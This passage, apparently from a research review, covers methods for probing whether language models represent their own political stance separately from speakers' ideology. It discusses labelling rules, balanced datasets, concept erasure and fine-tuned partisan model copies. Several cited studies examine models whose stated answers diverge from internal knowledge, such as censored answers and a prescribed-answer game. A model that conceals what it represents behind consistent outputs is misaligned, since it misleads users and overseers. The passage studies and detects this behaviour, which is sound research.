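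The models mostly recognised the absurdity. They accepted such a sentence more often when the speaker was reading its first half from a worksheet, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, so they responded to whether the speaker was asserting something. But what the models would say in a given state of belief didn't match what they inferred about a speaker who said it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences instead of reasoning about speakers. If so, a model that supports a carbon tax and adds that it believes in one may only be following a rule about how such sentences fit together.

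*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) makes a more direct comparison using a text-based game. The model plays in a room where people move objects between containers, and players who leave the room miss what happens there. At the end, someone has to name what is in one container, and the model can ask for information, share it or pass. To do well, it has to track when its teammate's information is out of date and when its own is.

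Ackerman tested 28 models. Without reasoning, recent models matched people at tracking what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. The gap remained when Ackerman asked six models who knew what, without having them choose a move. They were right 95.0% of the time about their teammate and 61.5% about themselves. When the prompt listed what everyone knew, accuracy on the self-knowledge task rose from 53.2% to 91.9%, so the models could follow the rules. With a written reasoning trace, some models reached human level on this task too.

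The "self" in this game is a character the prompt addresses as "you", and the state tested is ignorance about a container. Ackerman leaves open whether the gap extends to desires or intentions, and a political stance is a different kind of state from any of these. The results show that a model can describe another's state accurately and its own poorly, which makes self-report a weak source of labels, but they don't show that models lack a representation of their own political views.

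### Whose stance the default answer is

Suppose a model supports a carbon tax in every wording and order. Researchers still disagree about whether that makes the stance the model's own.

One view, held by Aldahoul and colleagues, is that a model's ideology is a relatively stable pattern of expressed positions. They point out that political scientists measure legislators' ideology in the same way, from their votes. This definition is easy to test and requires no claims about the model's inner life. It also fits the practical concern, which is what the model says to users.

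The objection is that a stable answer can conceal something else. In the study by Alali and colleagues, the answers from the Chinese company DeepSeek's model agreed with the Chinese government on all five questions about China, and on four of them every wording gave the same result. But Frank's experiments on censored topics showed that a model can consistently give the same answer while storing knowledge that contradicts it. This objection is strongest for questions of fact, because with a value judgement there may be no better answer hidden behind the stable one.

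Another view is that a model's "own" stance can only mean the stance of its default character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to others, including Shanahan and colleagues (2023). On this account, it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the underlying network, but the Assistant can have beliefs as a character in a story can.

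Some of the survey results fit this account. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions. The base models were mostly near the political centre and gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. The chat versions were all further left, close to the average strong Democrat, and answered more consistently. At least in these three families, much of the default stance seems to appear during the training that produces the Assistant.

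If the persona view is right, a model's own stance is a belief the model attributes to the Assistant. The test would then compare how the model represents the Assistant's view with how it represents a senator's. The two might share a format, as belief and fact did in the painted-cup experiments, but that wouldn't mean the Assistant has no stance.

The Assistant character may not account for all of a model's behavior, however. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from a network that only simulates the character to one that also has its own goals, and they are unsure which is closest to the truth. In one of their experiments, the user says that a coin flip will decide whether they ask for help with a dice problem or with poisoning a city's water supply, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue the user's sentence. It wrote "heads", the outcome that led to the dice problem, 88%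 of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across many versions of the test, while the base model was typically near 50%.

So a chat model's preferences can affect text it writes in someone else's voice. If this is true of political preferences, a model's own stance could influence its predictions of what a senator will say next, and a probe for speaker ideology might detect that influence.

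### Conditions for counting as a belief

A third position requires an internal state that plays the role of belief, in addition to behaviour. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Mendozza and Søgaard applied these conditions to factual beliefs. A state can satisfy each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

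Researchers can't test a probe's accuracy on value judgements, because a test of accuracy needs claims where the researcher knows the answer and expects the model to know it too. Herrmann and Levinstein already exclude contested claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", from tests of accuracy. "It is unfair to tax petrol more heavily" is harder still to test, since even a philosopher who thinks it is objectively true or false has no answer key for scoring the probe. The researcher can check whether the probe's reading matches the model's answers, but that measures agreement with behaviour rather than accuracy.

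Coherence does survive, because testing it doesn't require knowing the truth. If $p(A)$ is the probe's reading for a claim, expressed as a probability, it should satisfy

$$p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1, \qquad p(A \text{ and } B) \le p(A).$$

The negation again has to be exact, because a model can reject both "the carbon tax should rise" and "the carbon tax should fall" without contradiction, such as when it favors the current rate. A model can also be coherent without being consistently left or right, just as a person can support both a carbon tax and tougher policing without contradiction.

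Coherence is weak evidence of a model's own stance because many other things are coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a state that tracks what most Westerners believe. A state that tracks what a conservative would say could also be coherent, because a conservative who accepts a claim also rejects its negation.

Uniformity across subjects also applies to political stance, but a direction that tracks speakers' left-right ideology could meet this condition too. The test therefore needs some topics on which the model leans left and others on which it leans right. According to Aldahoul and colleagues, Mistral Large, for example, is liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. A failure to meet the condition would be harder to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and a model could have a settled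 view on each topic without storing all those views along one direction.

The condition of use, that the state affects the model's output, also applies to political stances, but it needs a different test. For factual beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether truer beliefs lead to better performance, and opinions about a carbon tax have no equivalent. Instead, changing the state should change the positions the Assistant takes, in questionnaires and related tasks, without changing how it describes the senator's position.

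Without the accuracy condition, coherence and uniformity cannot show whose view a state records. The use condition can, but only if the researcher already knows which answers express the model's own stance. The label has to supply that information, so it makes sense to define the label by the Assistant's stable behaviour and to apply the remaining conditions to whatever the probe finds.

### A rule for labelling

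Osman and colleagues provide a precedent. They asked about each post in five ways, covering alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support, and allowed "neutral" and "not sure" as answers. They treated the answers to these direct questions as a reliable signal only if at least four of the five agreed and none took the opposite side. They then compared this signal with the reply and the comment, and excluded cases where support and opposition both appeared or where no two methods agreed.

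Five prompts are too few to rule out luck. If a model chose between "support" and "oppose" at random with equal odds, all five answers would match one time in 16. A set of 500 items would then contain about 31 labels based only on chance matches.

A stricter rule could use 20 prompts for each claim, made from five wordings, each with the claim and its exact negation, and each with the answer options in both orders. The prompts would assign no persona and give no information about the asker. After the researcher reverses the answers to the negated claims, the item gets a label only if at least 18 of the 20 agree. Refusals and neutral answers count as neither side. For a model that tossed a coin, the chance of receiving a label would be

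$$2\cdot\frac{\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{422}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0004,$$

or about one item in 2,500.

The balanced design matters more than this figure because real prompts aren't independent coin tosses. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop the base version of Mistral Nemo because it chose the first option on every item. Under this rule, it would give ten answers on each side and get no label, as would a model that agreed with every statement.

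The design can't remove every bias. A model may guess the asker's politics from the question alone, as Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest, and all 20 prompts could encourage the same guess. Researchers could test for this by repeating the labelled items with askers from both parties.

The threshold also leaves some items unlabeled. If each prompt independently produced the model's usual answer 95% of the time, about 92% of items would get a label, but at 85% only about 40% would. In practice, disagreement probably clusters on particular items, so the researcher should report how many items get a label at thresholds of 16, 18 and 20 matching answers.

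The measurement has to allow "no stable stance" as a result, separate from "consistently neutral" and "consistently refuses". If a model supports a carbon tax in 11 prompts and opposes it in nine, using the majority answer as its label would train the probe on a position the model doesn't have. If most items in a carefully built set give similarly mixed results, the researcher has learned, before training any probe, that the model lacks a stable stance on most of them.

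## How to build test data in which the model and the speaker disagree

Once a researcher has labelled a model's stance on enough claims, she can look for claims where the model and the speaker disagree. She has to search for them deliberately because they are scarce in ordinary political text.

An invented example shows how their scarcity can make a probe's score misleading. Left-wing authors wrote 500 statements and right-wing authors wrote another 500. The model endorses 400 of the left-wing statements and 100 of the right-wing ones:

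| Author | Model endorses | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 400 | 100 |
| Right-wing | 100 | 400 |

Suppose a probe trained to detect endorsement is 80% accurate. A probe that had learned only the author's side would do equally well. It would answer "endorsed" for every left-wing author and "rejected" for every right-wing one, and it would be right 400 times in each half. These are confounded labels, because they agree so often that the score doesn't show which one the probe learned. Their correlation is

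$$\phi = \frac{400\cdot 400 - 100\cdot 100}{\sqrt{500\cdot 500\cdot 500\cdot 500}} = 0.6.$$

Now suppose the researcher draws 100 statements from each of the four cells. The correlation between the author's side and the model's endorsement drops to zero, and the probe that had learned only the author's side classifies 200 of the 400 statements correctly, or 50%. A probe that had learned endorsement would keep most of its accuracy.

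Balancing the set means discarding 600 of the 1,000 statements, because the rarest cells limit its size. The researcher could instead keep all 1,000 for training and give each statement in a rare cell four times the weight, but this would add no new examples of disagreement.

The cells that conflict with a left-wing lean will be rare for most current models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored seven of eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The exception was xAI's Grok, which averaged −7.8 and whose scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models. This spread matters more than the average for filling the rare cells, because a model that is left-wing on some issues and right-wing on others supplies examples of both.

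### When two labels match on every training example

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which two labels never differ in the training data. Its experiments use a game about a secret bit. The prescribed answer is the true bit in some contexts and the opposite bit in others, so each trial has one label for the truth and another for the prescribed answer.

In the truthful contexts, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are identical. If one researcher trains a probe for truth there and another trains a probe for the prescribed answer, they use the same activations and labels, so they get the same probe. We can't tell from the training data which of the two it detects.

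In the reversed contexts, the labels are opposites. Exchanging the positives and negatives turns an AUC of $a$ into $1-a$, so the probe's two scores add up to one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

The same would happen in the invented example if the researcher trained a probe only on left-wing statements that the model endorses and right-wing ones that it rejects. In the other two cells, the model endorses only the right-wing statements, so a probe with an AUC of 0.2 for endorsement would have an AUC of 0.8 for left-wing authorship. She might conclude that the model conceals its stance on these statements, when the probe had tracked the author's side.

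In Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu found that the final-layer probe trained on truthful contexts ranked trials almost exactly backwards in reversed contexts, with an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit. Probes trained on both kinds of context reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still present.

Mixed training separated the labels, but it also used about 700 examples instead of 350, including some labelled ones from the reversed contexts. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

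The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. In another version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but with the worked-out bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. A model's own stance on a carbon tax isn't in the prompt either, so it too may become readable only in later layers.

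Matching labels allow a reversal but don't guarantee one. Two other models gave the same answer in reversed contexts regardless of the bit, and the probe trained on truthful contexts still tracked the truth for both, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Jayabahu also found that training a new probe for each condition can create differences between conditions. The test used Llama-3.1-8B with 14 system prompts. In the reversed contexts, probes trained separately for each prompt had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a probe trained on a reference prompt and then frozen had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes scored perfectly on held-out truthful examples, but on the same reversed trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

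A researcher who compares the political probes of a base model and a chat model could make the same mistake and attribute a change in the probe to the model. Freezing the probe doesn't always solve this problem. When Jayabahu applied frozen probes to the version with the two numbers, their AUC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. It is best to report results from both frozen and new probes.

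### Earlier probes that found a character's answer

Probes trained without labels have a worse version of this problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2023, reads a model's activations for the same question with "yes" and with "no" attached. It looks for a probe whose two probabilities are confident and add up to one. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the activations for the two versions, the loss for one question is

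$$\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question fits this pattern perfectly, although the hope had been that few properties other than the model's knowledge would. If $h$ is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, setting $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ makes both terms of the loss zero. The property "a conservative would agree with this" can therefore minimize the loss just as well as "this is true".

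In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, processed film reviews. Each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The prompt then included the question "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is" and one of the two words. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive.

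The question was about "you", but the prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, so agreeing with her was a sensible continuation. Another possible explanation, from Farquhar and colleagues, is that the probes registered only whether the word after "I think it is" matched the earlier one.

Word matching is less likely to explain the results of the subtler test, in which the model had to name the topic of a text. In the sample questions, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, where she hadn't yet given an answer, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer, though the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

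Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same problem, because features for the beliefs of different political groups would help a model predict internet text.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built labeled data in which two characters disagree. They fine-tuned eight models on 12 sets of questions so that each model answered correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and made systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a total whose first digit is one too high.

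They trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. To see which answer a probe tracked, they scored it on the questions where the two characters disagree. An AUC near 1 meant it tracked the correct answer, and an AUC near 0 meant it tracked Bob's. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but some in later layers tracked whatever the model was about to output. Jayabahu saw a similar change with depth.

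The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When Bob's questions were also harder than those in training, it recovered 75% of the gap, reaching an AUC of 0.79 where the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87.

One set of questions comes close to attributed belief, because it asks whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the Northern hemisphere. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on this set, even for harder questions. This is encouraging for a political test, since it suggests that one answer can stay readable while the model gives another person's.

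But Alice was always right, so the probes might have been detecting what Alice would say rather than what was correct. A political test has the same weakness if the model's own stance always matches the Democratic position, because the probe could be detecting what a Democrat would say.

### Training on one label and finding the other

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) provides the closest template for a political test. Its two labels are whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model, when asked, judges it correct. In a political test, they correspond roughly to the author's side and the model's endorsement.

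Lu gave mathematics problems and questions about films to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and had each model answer every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each, asked the model in a separate prompt whether each was correct, and discarded judgements near 50%. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the judgement prompt, so that a probe couldn't just read the "yes" or "no".

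The important cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu learned directions from correctness labels alone in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight comparisons, the directions ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher, with AUCs between 0.567 and 0.874. So a probe can track a label it wasn't trained on. In politics, a probe trained on authors' parties might partly track the model's own endorsement, and one trained on the model's endorsement might partly track authors' parties.

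Lu also computed a separate direction for each label from the averages of the four cells. In the political case, let $\mu_{LE}$ be the average activation for left-wing statements that the model endorses, $\mu_{RR}$ the average for right-wing statements that it rejects, and so on. The two directions are

$$w_{\text{own}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{LE}-\mu_{LR})+(\mu_{RE}-\mu_{RR})\big]$$

$$w_{\text{side}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{LE}-\mu_{RE})+(\mu_{LR}-\mu_{RR})\big].$$

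Their sum is $\mu_{LE}-\mu_{RR}$, which is the only contrast available if the model endorses everything from the left and nothing from the right. Each cell average counts equally here, however few statements the cell contains.

Even this calculation can fail. Lu's direction for the model's own judgement still tracked that judgement across subjects (AUCs of 0.572–0.928), but the direction for correctness ranked the conflicting cases backwards (AUCs of 0.167–0.441).

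One possible reason is that the two directions overlap. Suppose the author's side moves the activation by $\pm a$ along $u$, and endorsement moves it by $\pm b$ along $v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one. Then $w_{\text{side}}=2a\,u$. On this direction, left-wing statements that the model rejects should score higher than right-wing ones that it endorses, but the average difference is

$$4a\,(a - b\,u\cdot v).$$

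With $a=1$, $b=3$ and $u\cdot v=0.5$, this is −2. The direction for the author's side would then rank the conflicting statements by endorsement, even though all four cells had equal weight. Unlike a difference in averages, logistic regression on balanced data can avoid this problem by finding a direction at right angles to $v$. A political test should use both methods and check each on the conflicting cells.

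### Crossing four properties

The author's side isn't the only thing that can stand in for the model's stance. A better design varies the lean of the claim, the speaker's party, whether the speaker supports the claim, and whether the model does. Suppose the model supports both a carbon tax, which is a left-leaning claim, and hiring more police, which is a right-leaning one:

| Claim | Speaker | Lean of the speaker's position | Does the model agree with the speaker? |
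|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a carbon tax | Democrat in favour | left | yes |
| Introduce a carbon tax | Democrat against | right | no |
| Introduce a carbon tax | Republican in favour | left | yes |
| Introduce a carbon tax | Republican against | right | no |
| Hire more police | Democrat in favour | right | yes |
| Hire more police | Democrat against | left | no |
| Hire more police | Republican in favour | right | yes |
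| Hire more police | Republican against | left | no |

With the carbon tax alone, the model agrees with the speaker exactly when the speaker's position leans left. Adding the police claim removes this link. But in all eight rows the model still agrees exactly when the speaker is in favour of the claim, so a probe for agreement could rely on words such as "supports". Adding one left-leaning and one right-leaning claim that the model opposes removes this pattern too, and gives a total of 16 combinations.

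If all 16 are equally common, no two of the four properties correlate. The model's stance also doesn't correlate with any combination of the other three, such as whether the speaker has broken with her party. A probe that responded only to surprising speakers would score 50% as a detector of the model's stance. The balanced stories about Noor work the same way, with two properties instead of four.

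The design depends on cross-pressured speakers, whose position on one issue goes against their party's. For example, a Republican might want a carbon tax to pay for lower income taxes. A prompt that includes a reason like this is less likely to look like a mistake.

Invented speakers make it easy to fill every cell of the design. An invented statement attributed to a real senator could conflict with information the model may already have about her record. One solution is to train on invented speakers and test on real politicians' actual statements. Some prompts should also convey the speaker's party through a biography instead of the word "Republican", or the probe for speaker ideology may learn to detect only that word.

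If the prompt ends with a question, the answer format also needs care. Jayabahu randomly chose the letters for the two answers on each trial, so that a probe for the answer couldn't rely on a particular letter. A political prompt could assign letters to "support" and "oppose" in the same way.

All prompts about the same claim share one label for the model's own stance. With 200 claims, ten speakers and four versions of each prompt, a researcher has 8,000 prompts but only 200 independent labels for that stance. If carbon-tax prompts appear in both the training and test data, a probe can memorise the "yes" label for the carbon tax.

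The researcher should therefore hold out whole topics and whole speakers. If she holds out a fifth of each, 64% of the prompts remain for training and 4% combine a new topic with a new speaker. The other 32% have either a new topic or a new speaker, but not both, so she can use them to test whether the probe depends more on familiar topics or on familiar speakers.

Adding more speakers won't make up for too few claims. If a probe is guessing, and gets each held-out claim either right for every speaker or wrong for every speaker, the 95% range for its accuracy is about 50% ± 15 points with 40 claims and 50% ± 5 points with 400.

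Claims on which the model has no stable stance shouldn't go into the "rejects" group. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about facts. They gave 16 open models true statements, false statements and statements about made-up things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary probes often confidently classified the made-up statements as true or false, although the models carried a third signal for such statements, separate from those for true and false. A political test could include claims that failed the labelling rule and invented policies, to check that the probe doesn't assign them a confident stance.

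Even with the full design, a probe could be picking up the views of some group of voters who share the model's exact mix of positions, such as left-wing on climate and right-wing on policing. Survey data would help the researcher find the group whose views are closest to the model's, so that she can add claims on which the two disagree.

### Selecting issues or changing the model

A researcher can fill the cells in which the model takes the right-wing side by searching for issues on which it already does. This leaves the model unchanged but requires many claims. If the model supports one in five right-leaning claims and 60% of claims pass the labelling rule, she would need about 830 right-leaning claims to get 100 that the model reliably supports.

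Selection can also tie the model's stance to the topic. When Aldahoul and colleagues classified models' replies in ordinary political conversations, Grok 4.1 Fast leaned conservative on war and the military, by 5.7 percentage points, while the other models leaned liberal. If a researcher took Grok's right-wing positions from military topics and its left-wing ones from health care, a probe could learn to detect military topics rather than political stance. Each topic should therefore include left-leaning and right-leaning claims that the model supports, as well as left-leaning and right-leaning claims that it opposes.

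The right-leaning claims that a left-leaning model supports are probably the mild ones, so a probe for the model's stance might instead detect how moderate a claim is. Matching the claims on public support would reduce this risk.

The alternative is to fine-tune one copy of a model towards left-wing views and another towards right-wing views. The left copy supports a carbon tax and the right copy opposes it, so the same claim appears with both stances. The claim's topic, wording and popularity can't explain the difference between the copies.

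The researcher has to train one probe on both copies together, because within the left copy, "the model supports the claim" and "the claim leans left" are nearly the same label. This is Jayabahu's problem again. Across both copies, support depends on the combination of the claim's lean and which copy is used. As with the label for Noor's belief, a linear probe given only those two properties could get at most 75% right.

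Researchers have published several such models, but few are suitable for probing:

- *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) introduced LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The left-wing training data included text from *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and the right-wing data included text from *National Review* and books by Thomas Sowell. The copies therefore differ in topic and style as well as in stance, and OpenAI's service doesn't give researchers the activations.
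- *PoliTune* (2024) used open Llama and Mistral models and paired each preferred answer with an alternative from the other party's side. Because both answers respond to the same instruction, this is a better-controlled recipe.
- *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) fine-tuned identical models on data associated with US conservatives and liberals.
- *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered several ideological positions instead of two. On two of its political tests, the models barely differed before fine-tuning but differed clearly afterwards.

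*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) comes closest to what a probing study needs. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat wrote left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on each set. The copies also moved left or right on subjects outside the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment, so a researcher could change a model's stance on a claim without training it on that claim.

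Graham and colleagues release their data but not the fine-tuned weights, so others would have to train their own copies. The open model they tested, Gemma-3 12B, shifted on average about half as far left as GPT-4.1 (0.09 compared with 0.17) and about a fifth as far right (0.04 compared with 0.19). A researcher would have to label each copy's stance again and keep only the claims on which the copies reliably disagree.

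Fine-tuning can also change more than political stance. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained to lean right became more likely to choose "right" over "left" in questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. Even training on balanced answers moved the model somewhat to the right, so a copy trained on them is a useful control. Rewriting the answers in a normal assistant's tone would help keep the voice constant, but doing so weakened the political shift.

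Putting sample answers in the prompt would be easier than fine-tuning, but it would add someone else's view to the model's input, so the model's answers would no longer measure its own stance. Graham and colleagues also found that five examples recovered most of the shift on economics but generally much less on other subjects.

The spread across topics also makes it harder to build a copy that is left-wing on the economy and right-wing on immigration, because training on one topic could undo the training on the other. Such a copy would be valuable because its stance wouldn't always match the claim's lean. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned four models on six political topics and compared their activations before and after. It found neurons (single units in the network) that responded to political fine-tuning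 in general and others that were specific to a topic.

The most serious objection is that fine-tuning may give the model a new default speaker. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers an identity from the training data and applies it beyond that data. If the right-wing copy now speaks as a conservative by default, its own stance and its representation of conservative speakers could share a direction, even if the original model keeps them apart. The researcher should train the probe on the two copies, freeze it, and test it on the original model with selected issues. If the probe predicts the original's stance on new topics, the result can't be due only to fine-tuning. If it fails, the original may have no signal for its own stance, or fine-tuning may have moved that signal to a different direction.

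## How to test whether the two representations are separate and used

A researcher with balanced data can train two probes on the same activations, one for whether the model supports a claim and one for whether the speaker is on the left or the right. Even if both score well, the model might represent both with a single signal, or it might use neither probe's direction when it answers. It makes sense to begin with tests that need only recorded activations, because they take little compute and may show that there is nothing worth steering.

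### Scoring each probe on both labels

Each probe should predict its own label and fail on the other one. These invented AUCs are for topics and speakers held back from training:

| | Model supports the claim | Speaker is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Own-stance probe | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Speaker-ideology probe | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Each probe scores close to 0.5 on the other label, as expected in balanced data if it has learned only its own.

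A single signal that added the two properties together would give a different result. If each property counts as +1 or −1, the signal is 2, 0, 0 or −2 in the four cells. When each kind of supported claim is compared with each kind of opposed claim, the signal ranks three of the four pairs correctly and ties on the other, for an AUC of 0.875. The AUC for the speaker's side would also be 0.875. Noise would lower both figures, but they would stay similar.

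He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that an overall AUC of 0.5 can hide differences within subgroups. For example, the own-stance probe might rank left-wing speakers higher on claims the model supports and lower on claims it opposes, and the two effects would cancel. The researcher should therefore also compute the speaker AUC separately for supported and opposed claims.

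### Why a low cosine proves little

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096} \approx \pm 0.016$. A cosine near 0 therefore doesn't show that two probes learned different properties, because two probes that learned nothing would probably have one too.

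Two probes can be at right angles and still detect the same property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that contains a property $y$ twice, $h=(y,y)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate and a probe that uses only the second have a cosine of 0, but their outputs always match.

It is more informative to correlate the readings of the two probes on held-out data. For weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and activations with covariance $\Sigma$, the correlation is

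$$\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^\top\Sigma\,w_2)}}.$$

In Jiang's example this is 1. The researcher can also train the own-stance probe twice, on different halves of the claims, and measure the cosine between the two versions. If it is only 0.3, a cosine of 0.1 between own stance and speaker ideology is only weak evidence that the two are separate.

### Erasing one property

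If the two properties are separate, removing one should leave the other readable. The simplest removal method is to project out the probe's direction, but this often leaves the property in place. Jiang tested this on small models that tracked things like the depth of nested brackets. A probe retrained after the deletion recovered its accuracy in every case checked. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after in one model, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another. The two-coordinate example shows how this happens, since deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0,y)$.

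*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more thorough method, least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

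$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two class averages and $\mu$ is the overall average. The method measures the activation along $w$, much as a trained probe does, but subtracts along $\delta$. In Jiang's example, $\delta$ points along $(1,1)$, so both copies of $y$ disappear. (That covariance matrix has no inverse, so the general formula uses a pseudoinverse.) *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply projecting out the difference in averages does the same job when the activations have zero mean and unit covariance, which raw activations generally don't.

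*LEACE* applies a similar test to gender and profession by erasing gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In the invented political example, suppose that erasing the speaker's side lowers a retrained speaker probe's score from 0.96 to 0.51 and a retrained own-stance probe's score from 0.84 to 0.83. Suppose also that erasing own stance lowers the own-stance probe's score to 0.52 and leaves the speaker probe's at 0.95. If one signal carried both properties, erasing either property would make both scores fall together.

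These scores have to come from held-out data because, as He and colleagues note, a fully trained logistic-regression probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit the eraser. The eraser removes only linear information, so a more flexible classifier may still recover the property.

Trying to erase author ideology using unbalanced data can remove the model's endorsement signal instead. In the earlier set, the model endorses 80% of left-wing statements and 20% of right-wing ones. If it represents its own endorsement, as +1 or −1, but nothing about authors, the average activation is still +0.6 for left-wing authors and −0.6 for right-wing ones. Equalising those averages deletes the endorsement signal, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses one signal for both its own stance and authors' ideology.

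He and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. When two yes-or-no labels correlate, an eraser can't hide one label both overall and within each group defined by the second label without destroying the second label's linear signal. They tested chest X-rays in which 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without a tube. After standard erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Balancing the data removes the conflict, but equal overall averages don't guarantee equal averages within each group. The researcher can check each group separately or use He and colleagues' variant, which erases the property within each group.

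### What a probe could learn without the model

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score by chance, provided it is trained and selected in the same way as the real probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. A researcher who reports the real probe's best layer should therefore compare it with the shuffled probe's best layer. She should also shuffle labels by claim, so that all prompts about a carbon tax, for example, still share one label.

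A control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, tests how much a probe relies on memorisation. In its original form, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For political stance, the researcher could give each claim a random "support" or "oppose" label. A probe with 80% accuracy on the real labels and 75% on the random ones would have a selectivity of only five points, and its accuracy on the real labels might come mostly from memorising the label for each claim.

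Control tasks are useful only where a probe can memorise labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that they don't suit experiments in which every test item is new. On held-out topics, a probe can't predict the random label of a claim it wasn't trained on, so the control score should be near 50% whatever the probe has learned. The control task is therefore most useful for prompts that combine a familiar topic with a new speaker. Low selectivity doesn't prove that a signal is missing. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity was negative for two grammatical properties because word identity was easier to decode than the properties.

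A text-only classifier can show whether the prompt's wording alone predicts the label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the activations with counts of three- to five-character sequences, weighted by how distinctive they were. If such a classifier predicts the model's stance on new topics with an AUC of 0.82, a probe with an AUC of 0.84 adds little. Character counts are a weak baseline, though, because they miss most of the meaning. A stronger baseline would predict this model's stance from the activations of another model with different political positions. If that works equally well, the label may follow from the content of the claims, and the probe may not have found anything specific to the model being tested.

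### The double dissociation

Neuropsychologists treat two abilities as separate when one patient has lost only the first and another has lost only the second, a pattern they call a double dissociation. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, since one ability may be easier to damage than the other.

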